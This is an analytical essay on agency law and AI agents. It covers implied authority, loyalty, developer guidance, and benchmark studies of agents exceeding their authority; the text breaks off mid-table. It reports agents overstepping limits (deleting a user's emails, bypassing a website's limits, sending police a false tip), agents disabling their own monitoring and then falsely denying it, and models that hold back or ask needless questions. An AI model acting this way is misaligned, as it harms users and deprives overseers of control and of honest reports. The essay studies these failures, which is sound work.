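Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, applied these rules to AI agents that buy things for people. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a legal scholar, noticed that both their fields have to deal with incomplete instructions. The law fills the gaps with implied authority, and AI researchers hope to fill them by aligning the system with people's values.

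In Riedl and Desai's main example, a principal asks an agent to send a document overnight without naming a service, so the agent may choose. Suppose she adds that it must arrive by 10 a.m. and cost no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. Both options fit her wording, assuming both services promise delivery by 10 a.m. Given recent problems with the mail, Riedl and Desai think the agent could reasonably pick UPS.

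Whether UPS is the better choice depends on why the deadline matters. Say the Postal Service arrives on time 90% of the time and UPS 98%. The extra $20 then buys eight percentage points of reliability, and it is worth paying if a late delivery would cost the principal more than

$20 / 0.08 = $250

A bid for a large contract would easily pass that test, unlike a catalogue. The agent can often tell from the envelope which one it has.

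If the only service that can deliver by ten costs $150, the agent can't satisfy both of the principal's terms. A human agent who paid would owe her the extra $50 if the overspend turned out to be beyond their authority. The parcel's purpose still seems to favour paying, since the bid might be worth $10,000, but the agent doesn't know why the principal set the $100 limit. Her account may be nearly empty, or she may want to hear about any large bill before she has to pay it.

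The shop owner's message count is a target, and an agent that understands her aim can tell her when pursuing the count no longer helps achieve it. A limit such as $100 usually protects something outside the task, so even an agent that understands the task perfectly may not know whether the limit could be relaxed. It therefore has good reason to treat clear limits as binding and to ask before crossing one.

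When a human agent exceeds a limit, the principal has a remedy. DeMott notes that a private limit doesn't bind outsiders who are unaware of it, so the courier may be able to claim the full $150 from the principal. She can then recover $50 from the agent and ends up paying the $100 she agreed to. An agent who is confident that she would approve can even risk his own $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the principal bears the full cost unless the developer pays. She therefore has to enforce the limit in advance instead of afterwards, perhaps with a payment card that declines anything over $100.

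Implied authority can also change with circumstances. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. People who send an agent for groceries presumably want a good price. But during an outbreak of bird flu, a terrible price may be the best available, and some households would rather go without eggs. An agent trained on ordinary shopping trips has little information about which its user would prefer.

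The duty of loyalty doesn't shift in this way. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase satisfies the instruction, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The company couldn't defend the purchase by arguing that the user had agreed to any price under $500. In DeMott's account, a principal's consent to disloyal conduct must cover a specific act or type of act, and the agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgement. Riedl and Desai think the usual training goals for language models (helpful, honest and harmless) don't fully cover this duty.

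### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 to make the interpretation of requests central to the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The previous version had already asked models to respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. OpenAI had illustrated misunderstanding with an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

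The new version describes two opposite errors, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that takes instructions only literally, or that just tries to please, is least useful in situations its users did not foresee. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI wants its models to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and to raise these things when appropriate. A model can tell someone about to send an angry email that she may regret it, but predicting that she would change her mind does not permit it to act as if she had.

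The guidance also says that if a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely readings where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to infer what people intend. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use such context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the present request. If the shop owner usually adds a voucher to her apologies but this time asks for a plain one, the assistant should leave it out.

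Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and the constitution's example of a request to fix one bug draws the line in a similar place. Mowshowitz says OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap. Both approaches seem to lead to the same conduct in everyday requests. The model works out the unstated standards, reports what else it notices and doesn't expand the job without saying so. The approaches are more likely to differ in situations the guidance doesn't cover. The shop owner can more easily predict what a model will do if it follows rules, but a model with good character may cope better with a situation that no rule describes.

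Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email may be open to this complaint, since raising a doubt about it takes a few seconds and does no harm. The case would be harder if the owner had dictated the email and gone to bed, and a supplier's offer expired in one minute.

### Whether a perfect follower must share its principal's values

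Both companies treat following a person's instructions as different from having good values of one's own. There is an argument that the difference disappears once an agent becomes good enough at following:

1. Following an instruction well means doing what the person means by it.
2. What a person means depends on what she values.
3. So an agent that followed instructions perfectly would share her values.

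If this argument is right, developers can't get an AI to follow instructions without also getting it to serve people's broader aims. That would matter a lot, since many people regard instruction-following as the easier goal, partly because nobody has to decide in advance what an AI should do with the distant future.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has proposed a version of instruction-following that he calls "do what I mean and check". The AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, tries to do it, and confirms its plan before any major action. Herd compares this AI to a good employee. The first time she is asked for a report, she repeats back which report she will prepare, where the information will come from and when she will finish. If she is told to increase sales of one product, she doesn't lure customers away from another of the company's products. Even if she is quite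 certain that her boss deep down wants a holiday, she doesn't arrange cover for the next month without asking.

The first two habits fit premise 1 well. The premise requires a follower to get right only what people mean by their instructions, which is a small part of what they want. The holiday, for example, may be what the boss wants most, but none of his instructions mean "arrange my holiday", and he would dislike having someone else decide it for him.

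Checking reduces the demand further. Suppose Lieber's servant has a 95% chance of guessing each of the eight unstated points correctly, and the guesses are independent. He gets all eight right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). If he describes his plan first and the housekeeper catches nine out of ten misreadings, his error on each point falls from 5% to 0.5%, and he gets all eight right 96% of the time, even though he has learned almost nothing new about her values. The improvement depends on him mentioning the doubtful points and on her listening.

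Premise 2 is true, but understanding most instructions takes little knowledge of the speaker's values. To buy soup meat, the servant needs to know about cuts, prices and butchers, and much of that would be useful in any kitchen in town. He doesn't need to know whether the housekeeper cares more about her family or her savings. Broader instructions require more knowledge of the speaker's values. One reader asked Herd whether people could simply tell a superintelligent follower to "take autonomous action to do the right thing". To understand that instruction, an AI would need to know nearly everything the speaker values, so the argument comes close to succeeding there, though not for a narrow instruction like "halve the messages by Friday".

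The step to the conclusion has a separate problem: it moves from knowing someone's values to being moved by them. A successful con artist understands very well what his victims care about. A court interpreter may grasp everything a defendant hopes for and want none of it. Similarly, a follower can treat the owner's values as evidence of what her words mean, while what moves it is the aim of carrying out her instructions. An agent that shared the values would have its own reasons to pursue them, and the two would part company in cases like these:

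| What happens | An agent that follows the owner | An agent that shares her values about customers |
|---|---|---|
| She cancels the free replacements halfway through | Stops sending them | Has a reason to keep going |
| She orders a rude reply that she is likely to regret | Warns her, then sends it if she insists | Has a reason not to send it |
| It notices a cheap way to please customers that she never mentioned | Tells her about it | Has a reason to go ahead |
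| She dies | Stops | Has a reason to carry on |

A defender of the argument could reply that the last column omits the value the owner places on making her own decisions. An agent that shared all her values would respect that too, and most of the differences would vanish. This is a good reply and may be enough for ordinary requests. But the owner doesn't value her control above everything. She would probably give up a little of it for enough returning customers, and an agent with exactly her values would be willing to make that trade for her without asking. In DeMott's account, an agent must by definition be subject to the principal's control, and the agent may not weigh that control against other benefits. The off-switch game also supports this objection, since a machine that is certain of a person's values has no reason to defer to her unless she never errs.

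The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the separation and wants developers to build on it. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, he describes AI systems whose only goal is to obey instructions, in intent as well as wording, and to report honestly on their actions. They would have to extend people's intent reasonably to new situations, but would not need an inherent love for humanity.

Barak also sees the danger in this. He mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles false and did not report an attack, and Mark Felt, the FBI official who leaked information about Watergate to the press. Barak thinks such disobedience has been essential to protecting people, but governments would not willingly deploy AI systems that behaved like these men. The two cases differ, though. Petrov's superiors wanted to hear about real attacks, so a follower that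 read its orders by their purpose might have done the same. No reading of Felt's instructions would have led him to a journalist. He had to care about something his superiors did not want him to act on, which a perfect follower would not do.

The collapse argument could apply again in another form if following instructions well included following ones the person has not given yet. The agent would then have to predict what she will come to want, which would require a nearly complete picture of her values. Barak ruled this out in an exchange with Herd. He takes following instructions to mean respecting the ones people have actually given, in their proper order of authority, and not hypothetical future ones.

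Herd warned that an AI that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to prevent the next one, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody cancels the order. Barak doubted that an assistant with common sense would take "fetch me coffee" as a reason to kill the person who might interrupt. Herd answered that a system can understand common sense without being guided by it.

Barak seems right about what the instruction means. "Unless I tell you to stop" is part of almost any request for coffee and could be a ninth item on Lieber's list. An agent can leave a person free to cancel without predicting whether she will, so the collapse argument doesn't come back. But Herd is worried about good faith, which skill at interpretation can't supply. He has suggested stating the agent's priorities explicitly: shutting down when told to comes first, staying open to new instructions second, and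 carrying out the latest instruction third. Herd concedes that this feels like a clumsy hack, though he thinks language models already handle ranked goals fairly well. He now thinks instruction-following is harder to achieve than he first believed, but still probably easier than giving an AI the right values.

### Whether a purpose can justify anything

If an agent may do whatever serves the principal's objectives, a clever one could defend almost any action. Open Casebook asks whether someone told to repair a car's brakes could open a laboratory to develop new braking technology, since that would also help people stop safely. The driver with the package might justify a games console by saying it would keep him alert.

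Both excuses use a more general aim to justify a different action. Section 2.02 rules this out by tying the objective to the particular job. The objective has to fit what the principal said and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances. A reasonable mechanic would not take a faulty brake as permission to spend money on research.

The principal's control is a further safeguard. Someone who serves another person's purpose is not that person's agent unless that person has the power to direct what they do. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), which DeMott discusses, the sponsors of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it in court after state officials had declined to. The sponsors said they were acting as the state's agents, and they shared the aim of the voters who had passed the measure. But the Supreme Court found that they were not agents,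 partly because they "answer to no one" and decided for themselves what to argue.

An agent is also bound by clear limits, even if it can find an indirect way around them. To pay a $150 bill, an assistant with a $100 limit might make two payments of $75 or get another assistant to pay part of it. Each payment would be within the limit, but the principal would still spend $150. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, in its revised guidance, tells its models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

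This reply to the objection is convincing for human agents, but it relies on conditions that may not hold for AI agents. Judges can say what a reasonable auctioneer would do because they have seen many auctioneers, but they have seen very few AI assistants. The owner also needs time to exercise control, and an assistant that works overnight may leave her no time to do so unless she has it stop after the first ten replies and show them to her.

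It also matters whether an agent uses the purpose to narrow an instruction or to widen it. If an assistant declines to delete messages or endorse an unusual cheque, the principal can usually still tell it to go ahead, but if it spends an extra $50, the money is already spent. When the purpose is in doubt, it therefore makes sense for an agent to let it narrow what the words allow, and to ask before letting it widen them. Asking takes time, though, and a parcel held until the principal answers may not arrive by ten.

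## Acting for the aim without permission

An agent that goes beyond its instructions without asking may still get a good result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. Emily asks her AI agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were advertisements, so she has lost nothing she wanted.

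An agent overreaches when it acts outside its authority, even if the action helps the principal. In law, an agent's authority extends to what it reasonably believes the principal wants done. A request for suggestions doesn't authorize deletion, so Emily's agent overreached, even though it picked the right emails. It is less clear whether she has much to complain about.

### Whether a good result excuses overreach

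On one view, only outcomes matter. Emily wanted a tidier inbox and got one, with less effort than reading a list and deleting the emails herself. If the agent had deleted a contract, the harm would be the loss of the contract, and the fact that the agent acted without permission would not make it worse.

The obvious reply is that the agent was lucky. Suppose it judges each email correctly 99% of the time. It will probably get five deletions right, but it has only a 13% chance of getting 200 right (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A defender of the view can accept this and judge the agent by its average results. If each correct deletion saves Emily three seconds and each wrong one loses her an hour, deleting without asking saves her time overall as long as the agent makes fewer than about one mistake in 1,200 emails, which an agent could achieve.

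But Emily may have asked for suggestions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Her employer may require her to keep certain emails, or she may want to know what is in her inbox. She may also be testing the agent before she trusts it with more, and it has deleted some of the emails she would have used to check its judgement. Once she knows that it may delete things when she asks for a list, she has to check her inbox after every request or take away its access. Either would soon take more of her time than the agent saved.

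The defender can count all of these as outcomes too. Almost everything that a rule against overreach forbids is then wrong on the defender's view too. The only exceptions are cases of overreach that harm nobody, that the principal never discovers and that the agent won't repeat when more is at stake. An agent can seldom know that it is in such a case.

Still, people don't treat every unrequested action as a failure. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students labelled 156 short scenarios according to whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the agent was about to take the same action, such as moving a meeting, but the user had asked for that action in one version and for something narrower, such as a report on calendar conflicts, in the other. Votes for acting fell from 80.6% in the first version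 to 52.8% in the narrower one, but a majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 narrower versions. The students may have cared only about the result, or they may have thought the request implied permission, in which case acting would not have been overreach.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pochampally and two co-authors in which participants often felt regret when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated the final work as successful. The outcome of the work seems to affect how serious an overreach is, but not whether it counts as one.

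The outcomes-only view would be safer to act on if agents overreached only where it did no harm. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is the case.

### How often agents overreach

Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark called AuthorizationBench in October 2026. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into an "authorization contract" that lists the instruction, the criteria for completing it and the actions that would fall outside it. In one case, a programmer asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent uses the programmer's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The benchmark scores completion and authorization separately, so this run counts as both a success and an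 overreach.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The tasks run in a simulated environment. In every task, the agent can finish within its authority, but nothing blocks the forbidden action. A simulated user replies only when the agent contacts it, and refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

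The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. A high completion rate did not imply a low rate of overreach. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GLM 5.3 overreached most often. Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes overreached without finishing the task. When a user asked it for a target figure from the workspace, it searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

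The 19.2% rate is more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often agents will overstep in everyday use. It doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what she authorized. Every task is based on a case in which an agent overstepped, and every task contains a pressure to overstep, which is malicious in 118 of the 286. The rate could be much lower on ordinary errands. The benchmark could also miss some overreach, because it counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract. *SNARE* (2026), which reports overreach on 19.51% of harmless coding tasks across 10,000 runs, is also more useful for comparison than prediction. Its method searches for scenarios that bring out the behaviour, so the close match between the two figures is probably a coincidence.

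### What raises and lowers the rate

AuthorizationBench allows four comparisons. The ones about harm and pressure use matched pairs of tasks, 91 pairs for harm and 87 for pressure.

| What varied | Overreach rate | Overreach rate | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% | Easily |
| Direct harm from overreaching | Harm: 17.9% | No harm: 20.8% | Quite possibly |
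| Kind of pressure | Malicious: 17.6% | Ordinary: 23.5% | Probably not |
| Consulting the user before finishing | Consulted: 14.0% | Did not: 21.6% | Probably not |

More reasoning made no overall difference to overreach, and none of the 12 pairings of model and harness changed reliably in either direction. This suggests that lack of thought was not the main reason agents overreached.

The comparison on harm is relevant to the outcomes-only view. Each pair kept the forbidden action the same but changed the value or sensitivity of what it affected. An agent guided by outcomes would overstep much less where overstepping did damage, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear difference (17.9% against 24.4%). Emily therefore has reason to worry about her agent even though it deleted only advertisements. An evaluation that counted only harmful overreach would also have missed 36.6% of the overreach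 Zhang and colleagues observed.

The malicious pressures were planted texts, such as a forged approval or a document containing an instruction to take the forbidden action. The ordinary pressures included a permitted route with more steps than a forbidden shortcut, an urgent item next to the assigned work, and an old instruction that no longer applied. Agents may resist planted instructions better because developers train models to distrust them, whereas taking a shortcut can look like good service. A company that tests its assistant only against attackers would miss the more common problem of ordinary pressures.

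Agents overreach a good deal less when told what the user has authorized. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when it ran on Sonnet 4.6. For 76 requests, Qu and colleagues compared prompts with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. Without the statement, overreach in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. However, they had picked these requests by hand, and the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader set that varied in four other ways.

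Pochampally's results also support stating limits explicitly. When a written rule settled what to do, three models chose correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. So these models can follow limits they are given, but have trouble inferring unwritten ones.

The harness may matter as much as the model. In Qu and colleagues' full benchmark of 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs, agents in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. In three more permissive products, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the other products, though its figures leave out runs that timed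 out. In a checked sample, about a quarter of the overreach flagged by the scoring rules was a false alarm.

OpenHands was also one of the three harnesses in AuthorizationBench, but it had almost no advantage there, as all three scored within 1.6 points of one another. The two studies used different tasks, models and versions, so it is hard to say why their results differed, but an owner shouldn't count on changing the harness to solve the problem.

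The result on consultation fits the theoretical case for asking, but it is only an association. Agents that ask may be more careful in general, or the limit may be easier to see in tasks that prompt a question. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and kind of task, and the odds of overreach were still 40% lower when the agent had asked. But they didn't adjust for the individual task, and they counted any question asked before the work was complete, even if it came after the overreach. The simulated user also answered at once and always refused what it should, which few busy people do. Switching off the agent's means of asking in a random half of the runs would show how much asking itself reduces overreach.

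Asking the user would only partly solve the problem, even if it explained the whole difference in overreach. Agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs. If they had done so in every run and overreached in 14.0% of them, the overall rate of overreach would have fallen by about a quarter.

### Forgotten limits, misread instructions and persistence

Emily's story closely resembles what happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, to her email. According to TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to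 the computer it was on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that she had repeatedly ordered it to stop.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait. A model can hold only so much text at once, and when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier part. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger this compression, and the compressed text left out the instruction. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a much smaller test inbox, where this fault could not appear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

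*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, measures overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Yue's agent would presumably score low, since it no longer had the instruction it was breaking. That matters for judging the agent's motives, but it doesn't lessen the harm to Yue, who lost the emails.

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 look more like misread instructions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent applied that limit to a repair as well, and turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another agent, while migrating a program, removed the program's connection to a monitoring system to match a reference version. It then told the user that it had not removed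 the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine coding instructions permitted weakening them. OpenAI says this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents kept pursuing their tasks with no further motive, but the company has no satisfying explanation. The false denial makes an innocent misreading less likely, though agents also misreport their work without any apparent motive. About one in ten of the complaints about agents that Mittal and colleagues collected concerned an agent that gave a wrong account of what it had done.

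Anthropic's disclosure of October 9 includes a clearer case of excess persistence. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that an agent exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying for it. Agents also submitted a federal form after being told not to, and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. They may have forgotten the instruction about the form or persisted despite it. The false tip is harder to classify, but an agent in a test may mistake a real website for part of the test. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

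Persistence becomes riskier as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of overreaching at each step, it has about a 3% chance of doing so at least once in 35 steps, the limit in AuthorizationBench, and a 63% chance in 1,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company ran into this problem before October. It paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. It restored limited access once it had added monitoring of whole runs and given users more control.

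Developers can also be slow to discover such incidents. Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI rated two of its new cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users of AI agents short accounts of 23 kinds of failure. These users generally thought the most serious kinds were also the hardest to notice, including bypassing security controls and acting without asking.

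### The cost of asking

The most direct remedy is for agents to ask more often, and users seem to mind questions less than overreach. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled delegated work. Of these, 498 were about work outside the task, 276 about consequential actions taken without asking, and only 81 about needless questions. Seventy-three users also rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing security controls.

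These figures may understate how much users dislike being asked. People post about what annoys them most, and a needless question is too dull to post about. Only 14 to 17 of the users rated each kind of failure, and they rated a single episode, not repeated questions. Complaints may also be rare because agents seldom ask. In AuthorizationBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 8.3% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%. If every agent asked as often as Sonnet 5, users would probably complain more, or start approving requests without reading them.

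A model can become more cautious without asking much more than people want. When Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what they would do, each made both kinds of error, measured against the students' majority view:

| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
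| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of unwanted actions is nearly 30 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, while its rate of unwanted caution is only 4 points higher. Compared with Flash, Flash-Lite reduces unwanted actions by another 5 points but increases unwanted caution by more than 5. The students often disagreed with one another, so their labels are not a firm standard, but Flash's improvement over Sol seems to add little unwanted caution.

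But these answers overstate how careful the models are in practice. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, and every model stopped to ask less often than it had said it would. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. Unlike the questions, the tasks didn't show the model a proposed action or mention permission. That difference may explain the drop, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it matters. An owner who wants to know whether an assistant will check with her should watch it work rather than rely on its answers about hypothetical cases.

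Models can also be too strict about taking initiative. In the pairs where the user had asked for something narrower, every model's willingness to act fell by at least 78 points, while the students' votes for acting fell by 28. The students often wanted the meeting moved, but the models, at least when asked for their opinion, would have left it alone.

How an agent asks matters too. Pochampally answered 227 of the models' questions with a plain yes. When an agent had only asked for permission, it went on to act 97.5% of the time. In nearly half the questions, the agent asked for something more, such as a choice between alternatives or a decision about timing, and a yes often left it stuck. If Emily's agent asks, "May I delete these 14 advertisements?", she can answer in a second, but answering 14 separate questions would take her longer than deleting the advertisements herself.

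Some safeguards work without the agent having to ask anything. Emily could give the agent permission to read her inbox but not to change it. That limit would have worked in Yue's case because it does not depend on what the agent remembers. However, Emily would have to do all the archiving herself, even after she had approved the list. She could instead let the agent move emails to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. She could then undo its mistakes during that time, though moving emails when she had asked only for suggestions would still be overreach.

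An agent that reports what it notices and leaves the decision to its principal keeps much of the value of initiative, but this works less well when the principal is asleep. Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant notices at 3 a.m. that the website is selling a $60 kettle for $6 and that ten people an hour are buying it. If it waits until 8 a.m. for permission to pause the sale, the owner loses $2,700. If it pauses the sale itself, it acts outside its job of answering messages, and it might be wrong, because the owner may have planned a promotion.

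The owner can settle this in advance by telling the assistant it may pause any sale where the price looks like a mistake, as long as it tells her right away. Pausing a real promotion for five hours would lose her some sales, but she could restart it in the morning. However, she has to anticipate the problem, which she is less likely to do before it has cost her $2,700.

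## Tasks as parts of a larger plan

The assistant that found a $60 kettle on sale for $6 could not tell whether the price was a mistake or a promotion, because it didn't know what else the owner had planned. A task is usually one part of a plan, and the other parts help determine which ways of doing the task are good.

### Plans with blanks in them

Gabriel cites Michael Bratman, the philosopher who has given the best-known account of plans that people leave partly blank. A review of Bratman's book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that the smaller plans that later fill the blanks must be possible to carry out together.

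Suppose the shop owner decides in January to move her stock to a bigger storeroom on 12 March. The decision creates new problems, such as finding a van and telling the couriers. It also rules out some solutions, including any van that is free only on the 13th. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility" in his *Précis of Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. Hiring the van is a smaller plan with details still to be settled, such as who will drive.

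Plans save thought by settling some decisions early. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, built this idea into a design for artificial agents with limited time to reason, in which a major role of plans is to limit further reasoning. If the move involves six decisions with five options each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. An owner who settles one decision at a time considers at most 30 options, so she will finish, though she may miss the best combination. For the same reason, she shouldn't reconsider the date because a van is $10 cheaper the next day, but she should if the new storeroom floods.

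Suppose she asks her assistant to reorder kettles. The supplier offers delivery on 12 March at a 5% discount, or on 16 March at full price. The earlier delivery looks better to an assistant that doesn't know about the move, but the pallets would arrive while everyone is busy emptying the storeroom.

Suppose a woman who is moving asks an AI assistant to order kettles. To do this well, the assistant has to know which dates and addresses she has already fixed, and how firmly. It also has to know which resources the order would take from the rest of the plan, such as the cash for the van, and what information other people need from it, such as how many pallets the van must carry. It doesn't need to know why she is moving. She may not think to mention the move, because she may not realise it has anything to do with the kettles. Letting the assistant read her calendar may help more than a longer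 instruction.

### The cake and the restaurant

An agent that sees its task as a means to a larger goal may respect the rest of the plan without needing a list of rules. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), using two stories about a chocolate cake.

In one story, a man cares about nothing except baking a single cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Then he finds that he has no cocoa. He wants cocoa only for the cake, so a melted oven or a smashed egg during the errand would be a loss. Unlike the cake itself, the errand therefore comes with limits, because he must not wreck anything else the cake requires.

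The other story takes place in a restaurant, where a chef cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it is a means to that success. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that he is likely to need for other dishes. Other chefs are cooking at the same time, so he also puts the eggs back where they will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are.

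Nearly every dish requires clean plates, counter space and money, so a chef who cared only about the cake he was making would take as much of them as he could. A chef who cares about the restaurant leaves them free for his colleagues, and wipes down a counter when he is best placed to do it.

Wentworth and Lorell note that this resembles corrigibility, roughly an AI system's readiness to stay predictable and open to correction. They also argue that if most people's goals depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoids interfering with those resources will seldom get in anyone's way, whatever that person wants. They suggest that a designer might therefore be able to leave out the final goal and build an AI whose highest goals have the same built-in limits as fetching cocoa.

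Commenters including Max Harms, an alignment researcher who has written at length about corrigibility, objected that the limits protect only those who share the goal and fail among adversaries. The essay concedes that the chef might happily ruin a taxi driver in another city. Rivals are worse off than strangers. If two shops want the last pallet of kettles before Christmas, one may win partly by leaving the other short, and being predictable only helps its competitor.

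These objections seem decisive against leaving out the final goal. The chef's limits come from the goal of making the restaurant succeed, and he can use the same goal to decide whose dish should wait when two chefs need the same oven. Without a goal like this, an agent that tries not to hinder anyone has no way to choose between people whose goals conflict.

The argument is still useful for agents that do share a goal. An assistant that treats "halve the messages" as a means to keeping customers has a reason not to spend the whole voucher budget by Tuesday, and to record its promises where the owner will find them. Acting on a shared goal is more flexible than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule of leaving everything unmentioned as it was, since a chef may use up the eggs if more are coming in the morning. But the chef has to remember the restaurant while he is busy with the cake and know what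 the other chefs need, and even loyal people often fail at both.

### Loyal departments and loyal teams

James March and Herbert Simon described in *Organizations* (1958) how people come to treat part of an organization's aim as the whole. A large firm divides its aim among departments, so that one sells and another keeps production costs down. Each department then judges proposals by its sub-goal. This can happen even when nobody is selfish, because people notice what fits their existing concerns, talk mostly to colleagues who share them, and receive information chosen for their jobs.

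DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested the idea in 1958 by giving 23 executives a long description of a steel company and asking what its new president should deal with first. Although the question was about the whole company, five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. The sample was tiny, and later studies gave less clear results. An AI agent whose prompt mentions only refunds has an even narrower view than those executives did, because it has no informal contact with people in other departments.

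Even agents who keep the whole aim in mind can fail to achieve it. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their theory, all members of a team want the same result, but each has different information and has to act on it.

Suppose one assistant orders kettles for the shop and another buys advertising. Each action costs $100. The shop earns $600 if it has both ordered and advertised, the supplier can deliver on time, and customers want kettles. Otherwise it earns nothing. There is a 50% chance that the supplier can deliver on time and, independently, a 50% chance that customers want kettles. The ordering assistant knows whether the supplier can deliver on time, and the advertising assistant knows whether customers want kettles.

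| What the assistants tell each other | Best plan | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
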